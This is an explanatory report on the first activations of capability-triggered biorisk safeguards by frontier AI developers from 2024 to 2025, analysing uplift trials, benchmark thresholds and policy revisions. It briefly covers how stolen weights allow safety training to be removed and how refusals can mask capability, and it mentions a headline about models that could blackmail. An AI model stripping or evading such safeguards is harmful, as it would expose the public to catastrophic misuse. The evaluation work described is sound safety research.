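# The first activations of capability-triggered safeguards for frontier AI models, 2024 to 2025

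## How developers tied safeguards to capability levels, 2023 to 2024

Capability-triggered safeguards are protections that an AI developer promises to add to a model once it reaches a level of dangerous ability that the developer defined in advance. They apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and address catastrophic harms, especially from biological weapons. Three founding documents set out the approach. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) into effect in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in December, and Google DeepMind with its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024.

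In 2025, developers first acted on their promises to tie safeguards to capability levels. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, the ASL-3 Standard, without determining that the model required them. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as highly capable in biology and chemistry, also without establishing that the model had reached that threshold.

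A capability threshold is the level at which a model's capabilities become dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, since the ability to help with an attack is only one of the things an attack requires. An activation is a developer's decision to release a model under the safeguards tied to a threshold. A precautionary designation is an activation made because the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, rather than because it has shown a crossing. The underlying strategy is detect-then-respond, in which developers test models for danger and add safeguards once the tests find it, before harm occurs.

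### From threshold to release

To set a threshold, a developer first works with outside specialists to identify who might attempt an attack, how they would do it, and what currently stops them. This is called threat modelling. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains that Google DeepMind then looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to play a part in the harm, and makes that set the threshold. The developer tests its models against the threshold at intervals. If a model reaches it, the matching safeguards must be working before release and, in some cases, before training continues.

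The tests measure stand-ins for the real danger, because nobody can let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of testing whether a model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen.

Such tests differ greatly in the resources they require, and developers tend to start with the least demanding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of common practice, describes a possible sequence. The developer first compares the new model with an older one that it already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can stop there. Otherwise, it checks whether the model removes a specific bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If no bottleneck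 seems to remain, novices attempt a simulated part of the whole task with and without the model, and the developer compares their success. The difference, called uplift, is how much better people do with the model than with other tools alone.

Testing is too slow to run continuously, so Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computation, and every three months to catch gains from later refinement. It also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. If models become dangerous at an effective compute of D, the tests should trigger at D/6. A model just below that threshold would face its next test by 4D/6, two thirds of the way to danger, which leaves evaluators time to finish while training continues.

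Google DeepMind chose a sixfold interval between tests and a sixfold buffer, which by the same arithmetic leaves no margin in the worst case unless the tests trigger earlier than planned. OpenAI promised tests at every doubling of effective compute and relied on forecasts instead of a numerical buffer. All of these figures depend on dangerous capabilities growing smoothly enough with compute for a buffer to be useful.

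### Deployment and security safeguards

The frameworks divide safeguards into two types because a dangerous model can cause harm if its users misuse it or if someone steals it. Deployment safeguards address misuse. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts, and limiting who gets access. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft.

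Deployment safeguards and security safeguards cannot replace each other. Securing a data centre doesn't stop customers from misusing the model, and a thief who runs a copy of the weights on his own machines bypasses any filter on the company's website. A thief can also remove safety training, which is one of the deployment safeguards. Anthropic judged that this would almost certainly cost someone with the weights less than one per cent of what the model cost to train. It therefore based a model's level on its underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not the model would refuse to use them.

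The two kinds of safeguards are also needed at different times. Deployment safeguards must be ready when people start using the model, which for Anthropic included its own staff. Security safeguards, which Anthropic called "containment" in 2023, must be ready as soon as there is something worth stealing, which can happen partway through training.

### The three frameworks as first written

All three documents contain a threshold for help with biological weapons. They differ in what the developer owed once a model reached it.

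| Framework | Biological threshold | Security once reached | Release once reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Access to the model "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", compared with search engines and textbooks | Non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights; states unable to do so without significant expense | Only after expert red-teamers fail to extract seriously useful help |
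| OpenAI, High | "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a threat; or help that lets an expert develop a novel one | Hardened against theft, by means that the security team chooses | Only if safeguards bring the risk score back to Medium |
| Google DeepMind, bio amateur enablement level 1 | "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" that increase the ability to cause severe harm | A level from 0 to 4, not yet assigned | A level from 0 to 3, not yet assigned |

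The thresholds depended on the words "substantially", "meaningfully" and "significantly", which no document quantified. Anthropic's policy did set a numerical pass mark for its other ASL-3 trigger, which covered models that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves autonomously. A model reached it by succeeding at half of a list of tasks simpler than full replication, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass on a task. The threshold for biological weapons, the first that developers would invoke, was one of the least settled. Anthropic was still developing the tests for it with outside experts, and acknowledged disagreement about which threats, abilities and increases in risk mattered.

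Anthropic organized its policy around ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that might give information about weapons, but information too unreliable or too similar to what a search engine offers to add much risk. For ASL-3, red-teamers (specialists who attack a system to find its weak points) would spend at least many dozens of hours on each subject. Anthropic would also run automated detection of misuse, keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and fix newly discovered vulnerabilities promptly, for example within half the time it would realistically take someone to exploit them to cause a catastrophe.

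The policy also required Anthropic to pause training if a model triggered a test before the security measures were ready. The company would then examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write better tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and consider deleting them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a summary prepared in response to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) described the original as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

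OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The CBRN levels depended mostly on how much training a user would still need. A model rated Medium could help existing experts create a known threat. A model rated High could help someone who had taken only an introductory undergraduate course do the same. A model rated Critical could enable anyone to do so, enable an expert to create something on the scale of the most dangerous known agents, or run the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the levels to High and Critical.

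OpenAI was to score each model twice in each area, once before safeguards and once after. The score before safeguards determined how much security the model needed. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. A model with High ability could therefore still reach the public if safeguards lowered its score to Medium or below. OpenAI added that restricting a model to trusted parties might count as such a safeguard. OpenAI (2025) restated the limit on development in February of that year. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the document but found it vague in several places and thought the Critical thresholds were too high, because a mistake at that level might be irreparable.

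Google DeepMind called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The first set covered biology and left chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as candidates for later. A separate level covered help for people with doctorates in developing novel agents. The framework was the least committal about how to respond. If a model passed the early-warning tests, Google DeepMind would write a response plan, but it had not yet decided which threshold called for which level of protection. If safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause development or deployment or adopt further measures, such as more precise tests. The company described the framework as exploratory and aimed to have it in force by early 2025, well before it expected the risks to appear.

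### Rule-out and rule-in tests

A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold, and a rule-in evaluation that it is above. The two need different cutoff scores. In a hypothetical example, a developer has a 100-point test on planning the steps towards a pathogen. Its experts agree that a model scoring under 40 fails too often to be of real use to a novice, and that a model scoring over 75 supplies nearly everything a novice lacks. A score under 40 therefore rules the threshold out, a score over 75 rules it in, and a score in between, such as 60, does neither.

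Running the test again will not help much. Even if the evaluators knew that the score was exactly 60, they would not know whether 60 is dangerous, because experts can place the threshold only between 40 and 75. The model gets some steps wrong, and whether a determined person could get past those errors depends on factors the test does not measure, such as laboratory skill and access to materials. Anthropic used bands of this kind in its 2025 virology tests of Claude Opus 4, with a rule-out mark of 50 per cent, a rule-in mark of 80 per cent, and further evaluation for scores in between.

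It is also harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A developer can prove that an ability exists by getting the model to display it, as *Safety Cases* (2024) observes, but a model might not reveal everything it can do. In the invented example, the public version of the model might score 20 simply because it refuses most of the questions. A low score is weak evidence unless the developer has tried hard to raise it, so developers test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, and may train it further on the test tasks to bring out hidden ability.

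When a model scores 60, the developer can run a more expensive test or apply the safeguards without waiting for an answer. The Frontier Model Forum lists both options for models that appear able to remove a bottleneck. The choice depends on where the developer places the burden of proof. A company that must rule out the capability before releasing a model under ordinary safeguards treats 60 much as it would treat 85, while a company that waits for tests to confirm the capability treats it like 30. Anthropic's policy leaned towards the first approach, because its tests were meant to trigger before a model reached the real threshold. OpenAI required safeguards when a model reached High "or was forecasted to" reach it, and left its advisers to judge how strong the evidence was.

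### What detect-then-respond depends on

Five conditions have to hold if the strategy is to prevent harm, and a failure of any one of them can defeat it.

Capability-triggered safeguards depend on tests that can detect dangerous capabilities. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which presents a theoretical model of such testing, treats a test result as an estimate of a lower bound, since an AI model may be more capable than the test shows. Anthropic acknowledged the same limitation in its policy, writing that no one could yet truly put an upper limit on what a generative model can do. The paper also advises anyone building up a set of tests over time to divide the money between tests near the current frontier and tests for much more severe abilities, so that a sudden jump does not go unnoticed for long.

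Someone also has to decide what to do when a test result is unclear. At OpenAI, a Preparedness team ran the tests and a Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate made the decision, without the group if necessary, and the board could reverse it. Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer who reported to the board each quarter. Under both arrangements, the company that wants to release the model also interprets its ambiguous scores. OpenAI did promise audits by independent third parties, either at a frequency set by the advisory group or when OpenAI's leadership or board requested them. Mowshowitz's objection applies here too: the framework works only if the people who run it honour its spirit and do not game the metrics.

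Securing a company against theft takes long preparation, and a developer that waits until a test result triggers the requirement will have to either stop work or proceed unprotected. OpenAI gave this as its reason for investing in forecasts. Anthropic was already preparing its ASL-3 measures in September 2023, when it thought they might become relevant within a year or two.

A safeguard that is ready may still be too weak. OpenAI planned to repeat its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, and Anthropic relied on experts trying and failing to get past the safeguards, so confidence in both cases depends on how hard the testers try. At its second deployment level, Google DeepMind would set a robustness target and release the model only after showing that the safeguards met it. At the next level, the company would be highly confident that no one could access the dangerous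 capability at all, but it described the technical options for achieving this as an open research problem.

Finally, the developer has to accept the drawbacks of its safeguards. Dragan and colleagues conceded that stronger measures may slow innovation and reduce access to the models. OpenAI told its advisory group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as safety allowed, and to recommend a pause only as a last resort. Anthropic went furthest and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training, although it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. Ordinary commercial rivalry is a more likely source of pressure. In the 2024 theoretical model, competition between laboratories can leave too few resources for testing and keep a company from acting on a good estimate.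 In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* devoted an appendix to commitments related to competitors.

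## Models that came close to the trigger, September 2024 to April 2025

OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. It rated the model Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, up from Low for its earlier model GPT-4o. Medium meant that the model could help existing experts create a known threat but could not help novices do so, which would have made it High. Much of the difference lies in laboratory work, which experts can already do. A model mostly saves them time on planning, while novices need someone to teach them the laboratory work and explain why an experiment failed.

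### The case for rating o1-preview Medium

The main evidence in the o1 system card by OpenAI (2024) came from 44 biologists who compared answers from several models with answers that human experts had written using the internet. The questions covered making a biological threat, from acquiring an agent to releasing it. The biologists judged answers from the version of o1-preview without safety training to be more accurate than the experts' answers in 72 per cent of comparisons, and easier to carry out in a laboratory in 74 per cent. GPT-4o won 52 and 54 per cent of its comparisons on the same measures, roughly on par with the experts.

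Six other experts worked with o1-preview for a week, and all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. Two said it had given them information they would not have found online. They also noticed that it often invented citations and struggled with the details of very long protocols.

OpenAI concluded that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It considered this risk limited because such people already know a great deal, but thought the ability might be an early sign of what was coming. It ruled out a High rating, reasoning that a novice would need hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace.

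OpenAI could release a model rated Medium, so o1-preview needed only the usual refusal training and moderation. The Safety Advisory Group gave the model the same rating before and after safety training, to err on the side of caution, but this did not affect the release.

### Whether the tests ruled out High

Soon after the launch, Luca Righetti, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, questioned the verdict in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. He argued that a substitute test can show that a model is below High only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. OpenAI had relied on three multiple-choice tests of laboratory knowledge, and he thought none met both conditions.

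| Test | What it asks | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | How to fix errors in common laboratory protocols | 81% | About 79%, with internet access |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Details known mainly to people who have done the work | 67 to 69% | No figure in the o1 card |
| Cloning Scenarios | The outcome of multi-step work with DNA | 36 to 39% | 60%, with specialist software |

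On ProtocolQA, the model did about as well as experts with a search engine. On the tacit knowledge test, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether its score of 69 per cent was a failure or matched the experts. The model fell well short only on Cloning Scenarios, which is meant to measure how much a model helps professional biologists with new research. A model could fail that test and still be useful to a novice. OpenAI also used only 33 questions, so each one changes the score by three points. Four of the five model versions it tested scored 39.4 per cent, or 13 correct answers.

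Righetti also doubted that the tests showed everything the model could do. The model had to answer the cloning questions in one go, without the DNA software that human experts use, whereas a novice could work through a problem with it piece by piece. In an earlier OpenAI test with long biology questions, novices had scored 20 to 30 per cent with the internet and 50 to 70 per cent with GPT-4o, although GPT-4o alone may have scored close to zero. However, the US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview DNA software in a pilot study and saw no clear effect on the cloning test.

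A hands-on study would have been more informative. OpenAI was developing one with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released the model before getting results. Righetti credited the company with publishing enough detail for others to check its reasoning. He concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and that OpenAI might not be able to tell either.

The developer of BioLP-Bench, another test of laboratory protocols, also pointed out in the comments that GPT-4o and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA, at 53 and 48 per cent, but scored 17 and 7 per cent on BioLP-Bench. Harder questions would explain why both scores fell, but not why the gap between the models widened. The two tests may therefore measure different things, though both are meant to measure troubleshooting skill.

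### Deep research and o3

OpenAI also rated its next reasoning model, o3-mini, Medium in January 2025 (*o3-mini System Card*). In February, it released deep research, a tool for multi-step web research that ran on an early version of a larger model, o3. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) kept the rating at Medium but warned that several biology tests indicated OpenAI's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". That ability would raise their rating to High, and OpenAI expected them to reach it "in the near future", a forecast it repeated in June 2025.

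In February, OpenAI published some of the information Righetti had found missing, including expert scores for the tacit knowledge test. A PhD expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 per cent, and the experts' consensus answers scored 80 per cent. If the questions had not changed, o1-preview had already outscored about four fifths of individual experts in September, as Righetti had suspected.

OpenAI also rewrote the 108 multiple-choice ProtocolQA questions to require written answers, and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42 per cent and deep research scored 28 per cent at best, a much clearer failure than any of the multiple-choice results. On the multiple-choice version, an older model, o1-preview, had roughly equalled the experts.

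Most of the other biology tests could do little to show that a model was safe. Deep research beat the expert score on BioLP-Bench, and OpenAI described its long-form questions on biological threats as close to saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to tell strong models apart. Specialists from the firm Signature Science found the model's ideas for new biological threats more inventive than o1's, but none was both novel and technically feasible. Another group of experts, after limited use of the model, judged that it would not "fully" enable the average novice. That judgment doesn't rule out substantial partial help, so the case for Medium rested heavily on the rewritten ProtocolQA and on expert opinion.

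OpenAI said it was investing more in safeguards, and that its existing measures included filtering dangerous material from training data and monitoring for CBRN misuse. It also called for tighter physical security around materials that could be used in a weapon, on the assumption that a lack of knowledge would soon be less of an obstacle. In April 2025, it released o3. OpenAI judged the model to be below High but added extra monitoring for biological misuse.

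### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic gave a similar warning in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under its ASL-2 safeguards. The next level, ASL-3, was required once a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the model as "sufficiently far away" from that threshold.

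Much of the evidence came from an uplift trial. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Participants | Average score with internet only | Average score with Claude as well | Ratio |
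|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited through the firm Sepal | 24% | 50% | 2.1 |
| Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |

Anthropic had decided in advance that an average score of 80 per cent with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, while a score under 50 per cent would suggest that several key steps were wrong. Both groups scored between these marks. Anthropic also looked at the ratio between the groups' scores. Its threat analysis had suggested that a fivefold uplift in a real-world trial would add significant risk and that up to 2.8-fold would be acceptable. As a cautious proxy, Anthropic applied a similar limit to the written plans, and the model's uplift was within it.

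The ratio could show that the model was below the threshold, but it could hardly have shown that the model had reached it. People who had only the internet scored about a quarter of the available points, so a fivefold uplift was impossible. Even perfect plans from the assisted groups would have produced ratios of only 4.2 for the Sepal participants and 3.7 for the employees. To exceed 2.8, those groups would have had to average about 67 and 76 per cent respectively.

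One employee scored 91 per cent with the model's help, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model over three days and also found critical errors.

The automated tests were weaker evidence for the verdict. On a 13-part virology task that Anthropic had developed with Deloitte and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, the model scored 69.7 per cent, between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds. It reached human level on a set of public laboratory questions, which Anthropic then stopped treating as a valid rule-out test. The model scored clearly below the threshold only on a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, where it beat the experts on 17 and Anthropic had set the threshold at 27.

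Because the results were so mixed, Anthropic added several rounds of debate between the team that ran the tests and a second team assigned to criticize its conclusions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided on ASL-2, but warned of "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". The company also sped up its work on classifiers and monitoring. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a blog post on the release, summed up the card as good news for now from a company "rapidly approaching the danger zone". After the launch, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

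### The Virology Capabilities Test

Both companies also used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's set of questions about practical virology problems. Many of the questions combine text with images. SecureBio kept them private at first, which reduced the chance that a model had seen the answers in training or could look them up. The major developers shared the questions through the Frontier Model Forum, which gave them a common measure.

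Anthropic used the harder format, in which the model sees several statements and must select all the correct ones and no others. With five statements, random guessing succeeds about once in 32 tries. OpenAI asked its models to choose a single answer to each of 350 questions, and a random guess among five options is right one time in five. Scores from the two formats are therefore not comparable. When the test became public in April 2025, the reported average for expert virologists was 22.1 per cent in the harder format. Deep research had reached 62 per cent in the easier one, 21 points more than GPT-4o.

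Anthropic and OpenAI each compared their models with humans in the same format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every model that OpenAI tested scored above the human baseline. Anthropic did not treat this as proof of danger, because the expert scores it collected with Deloitte showed that specialists did well only within their own branch of virology. A broadly trained model can therefore outscore an average expert fairly easily, so Anthropic set its threshold at consistent expert-level performance across all the branches.

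A multiple-choice test also cannot show whether a model can find a fault without being offered the answer, and the rewritten ProtocolQA suggests that this matters a great deal. It cannot show whether a novice could act on the model's advice either, since someone who knows which step failed may still lack the skill to repeat it properly. Anthropic was unsure how much this lack of skill protects the public. Most of the experts it consulted considered hands-on knowledge important, but some thought its importance might be overstated. A high VCT score is therefore poor evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, although it does mean the test can no longer help show that the model is below it.

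### New rules before the first activation

Both companies rewrote their policies during these months. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 15 October 2024, and the company listed at the same time where it had fallen short of the original. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several answers. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to provide the promised sixfold safety buffer, because it could not predict the buffer confidently with its methods, and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

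Version 2 extended the testing interval from three months to six so that evaluators would not have to rush. This may produce better tests, but it also gives a model more time to improve between them, and without a dependable buffer nobody can calculate how much warning remains. Anthropic also published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards with the new version, including real-time classifiers. A smaller revision in March 2025 added a higher CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Another on 14 May 2025 narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security measures had to protect against.

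OpenAI's second version followed on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) redefined the High threshold that deep research had been about to reach.

| Part of the High threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Person helped | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course | A novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
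| Amount of help | "meaningfully improved assistance" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| Point of comparison | None in the definition | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| Threat | Any CBRN threat | A known biological or chemical threat |
| Help for experts | High if it lets them develop a novel threat | No longer part of High |

The threshold for helping novices stayed roughly the same, but the new wording makes it easier to apply. Because models keep improving, the comparison needs a fixed reference point. If a developer compared each new model with the best tools on sale at the time, including other AI models, each improvement might look small even as the total help grew large. Anthropic had also chosen a fixed reference year, 2023.

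The threshold for helping experts became less strict. Help with a novel threat now counts only at the Critical level, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because studying them fully requires access to classified information.

OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium ratings, saying they had played no operational part in its work. But the move from Low to Medium had shown outsiders that the models were getting closer to High. From April 2025, the formal rating showed only whether a model had reached High or Critical, and any earlier warning depended on what OpenAI chose to write in its system cards.

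OpenAI also changed its test for release. It now had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, rather than bring a model's score back down to Medium. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under certain conditions, it could relax the requirement if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections.

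OpenAI starts with automated tests to decide whether a model has reached the High threshold. Each test has a score that indicates a possible crossing. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with its other evidence, then finds that the model has crossed the threshold, finds that it has not, or asks for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study. The framework does not list an option to treat a model as High while the question remains open, but it commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross, even before a formal finding.

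## Why Anthropic could not rule out the threshold for Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard, which it had never applied to a model before. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same day under the older ASL-2 safeguards. According to the *System Card* (2025) for the two models, Anthropic treated them differently because of the CBRN-3 threshold, the level of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons at which a model requires ASL-3. Anthropic was satisfied that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. It had not determined that Opus 4 was above it, but could not "clearly rule out" the risk.

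Perrigo called the launch the policy's "first real test" in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the magazine that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", but that the company did not claim to know it was risky. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* also carried the quote.

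### A decision made before the results

After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, Anthropic decided to give its next top model stronger protection, before it knew whether that model, Opus 4, needed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons. The company wanted to be able to apply the protections before they might be required, and it wanted to start early because it expected the first version to need a lot of correction. Opus 4 came out 87 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so less than three months passed between the decision and the release. Anthropic could work that fast because it had been preparing parts of the standard since 2023.

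The decision therefore rested on a forecast, and no test of Opus 4 had to come back positive first.

Anthropic could still have kept Opus 4 at ASL-2 if tests had shown it to be well below the threshold, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) before the launch that this remained possible. Anthropic also needed tests to show that Opus 4 did not require the stricter ASL-4 Standard, and used them to decide which standard Sonnet 4 needed. It therefore concentrated on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, and did not list whether Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold among these priorities. This was a sensible use of time if Anthropic was going to apply the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 anyway, but it left the public with less evidence about whether the model had crossed the threshold than a contested release might have produced.

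Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different points in training, some of them helpful-only. Its report to the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, included the highest score that any version had reached. The public system card mostly gives results for the final models, so the decision-makers may have seen higher scores than outsiders did. Anthropic also withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish.

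Nearly all of the published evidence concerns biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested the models for nuclear and radiological risks, and those results are not public.

### The planning trial

Anthropic repeated the planning trial it had run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Deloitte again graded the plans. Groups of 8 to 10 people, recruited through Sepal AI and Mercor, had up to two days to write their plans. The groups with Claude could also use its extended thinking and research tools.

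| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant had at least one critical failure, a mistake that would have stopped the plan from working. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published that September, adds that people who used the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these mistakes than the control group.

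Anthropic kept its February limits of 2.8 for acceptable uplift and 5 for significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower limit, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. The control group scored 25 per cent, so an uplift of 2.8 would have required an average score of 70 per cent, seven points more than the Opus 4 group achieved.

The upper limit was again out of reach if scores stop at 100 per cent, because reaching it would have required an average score of 125 per cent. Ho and Berg (2025) described the same problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, and pointed out that Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

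Anthropic also expressed the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggested that it might be the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the assisted group's score. On that definition, 0.8 is equivalent to a ratio of 5 and just as unreachable. Opus 4 scores about 0.60, below the 0.64 that corresponds to the acceptable limit of 2.8. If raw uplift is simply the difference between the scores, the assisted group would have needed to score 105 per cent. Anthropic may instead have meant the assisted group's average score, since in February it had set an average of 80 per cent as its sign of ASL-3 capabilities. That limit could be reached and corresponds to a ratio of 3.2, and Opus 4 would have been 17 points short of it.

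The groups were also too small to establish whether Opus 4 was above or below the 2.8 limit. Anthropic did not explain what its ± figures measure. Taken at their extremes, they allow an uplift anywhere from 1.3 (50 per cent against 38) to 6.3 (76 per cent against 12), a range that includes both limits. This overstates the uncertainty, because the two groups would have to be at opposite extremes. If the figures instead describe the spread between individual participants, and each group had nine members, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.5. A measured 2.53 would then be compatible with a true uplift of 2.8, but a true uplift of 5 would be very unlikely. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a standard error of about 0.3, so its 1.70 is clearly below 2.8.

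Anthropic's policy was another reason to keep some distance from the limit. Anthropic had promised to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after improvements that a moderately resourced group could make, and to allow for the possibility of someone stealing or adapting the model in the months after testing. An 11 per cent increase in the ratio would have taken Opus 4 to 2.8.

The trial may also have exaggerated the danger. Anthropic had derived its limits for real-world attempts, not written plans, so an uplift of 2.53 on paper might correspond to much less in practice. The rubric awards points for each part of a plan, but an attack succeeds or fails as a whole. Every plan contained a critical failure, so participants produced no workable plans with or without Claude. The trial shows that Opus 4 brought novices closer to a workable plan, but it cannot show how much the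 model raised their chance of success.

The grading rubric had also changed. Anthropic originally reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the same model scored 1.53 on Deloitte's updated rubric, more than a quarter lower, while the limit stayed at 2.8. Comparisons between models graded on the new rubric are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the limit. On the new rubric, Opus 4 scored 2.53, well above Sonnet 4 at 1.70 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.53.

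### The rest of the evidence on Opus 4

The other biology tests gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology task 1 | Under 50% rules ASL-3 out, over 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long-form virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 | Better on 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
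| Four sets of laboratory questions from LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Approaching human level |

In the long-form virology tasks, the model works as an agent with tools and must complete a series of design and laboratory protocol steps. Opus 4's 83 per cent on one task is the only published biology score for either model above a cutoff that Anthropic had labelled as ruling ASL-3 in. The company did not treat the score as conclusive and wrote only that the results on the two tasks increased its level of concern.

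One reason for caution is that the 83 per cent is the model's best score in five attempts. Using the best score is a fair way to find out what a model can do, but a novice given five different answers would still have to know which one was right. Anthropic made the same point about a set of unusual biology questions, on which Opus 4 averaged 45 per cent but reached 81 per cent when graders counted the best of 30 attempts. It considered the average more realistic because an attacker could not check the answers. The improvement on the virology tasks also came mainly from the design part, which is better evidence of knowledge than of an ability to guide someone through laboratory work.

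Anthropic gave more weight to the judgement of specialists. Deloitte's staff again questioned the models for three days and reported whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They saw substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but also found critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding. Several outside testing partners said that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic did not publish their reports, so outsiders cannot tell what the difference was.

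On the questions about biological weapons, however, Opus 4 did not improve on its predecessors. It did better than experts on 17 of 33, but Anthropic considered the test unreliable because people grade it by hand. Anthropic's own records show that scores for the same model can change, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet given a 17 in February and an 18 in May.

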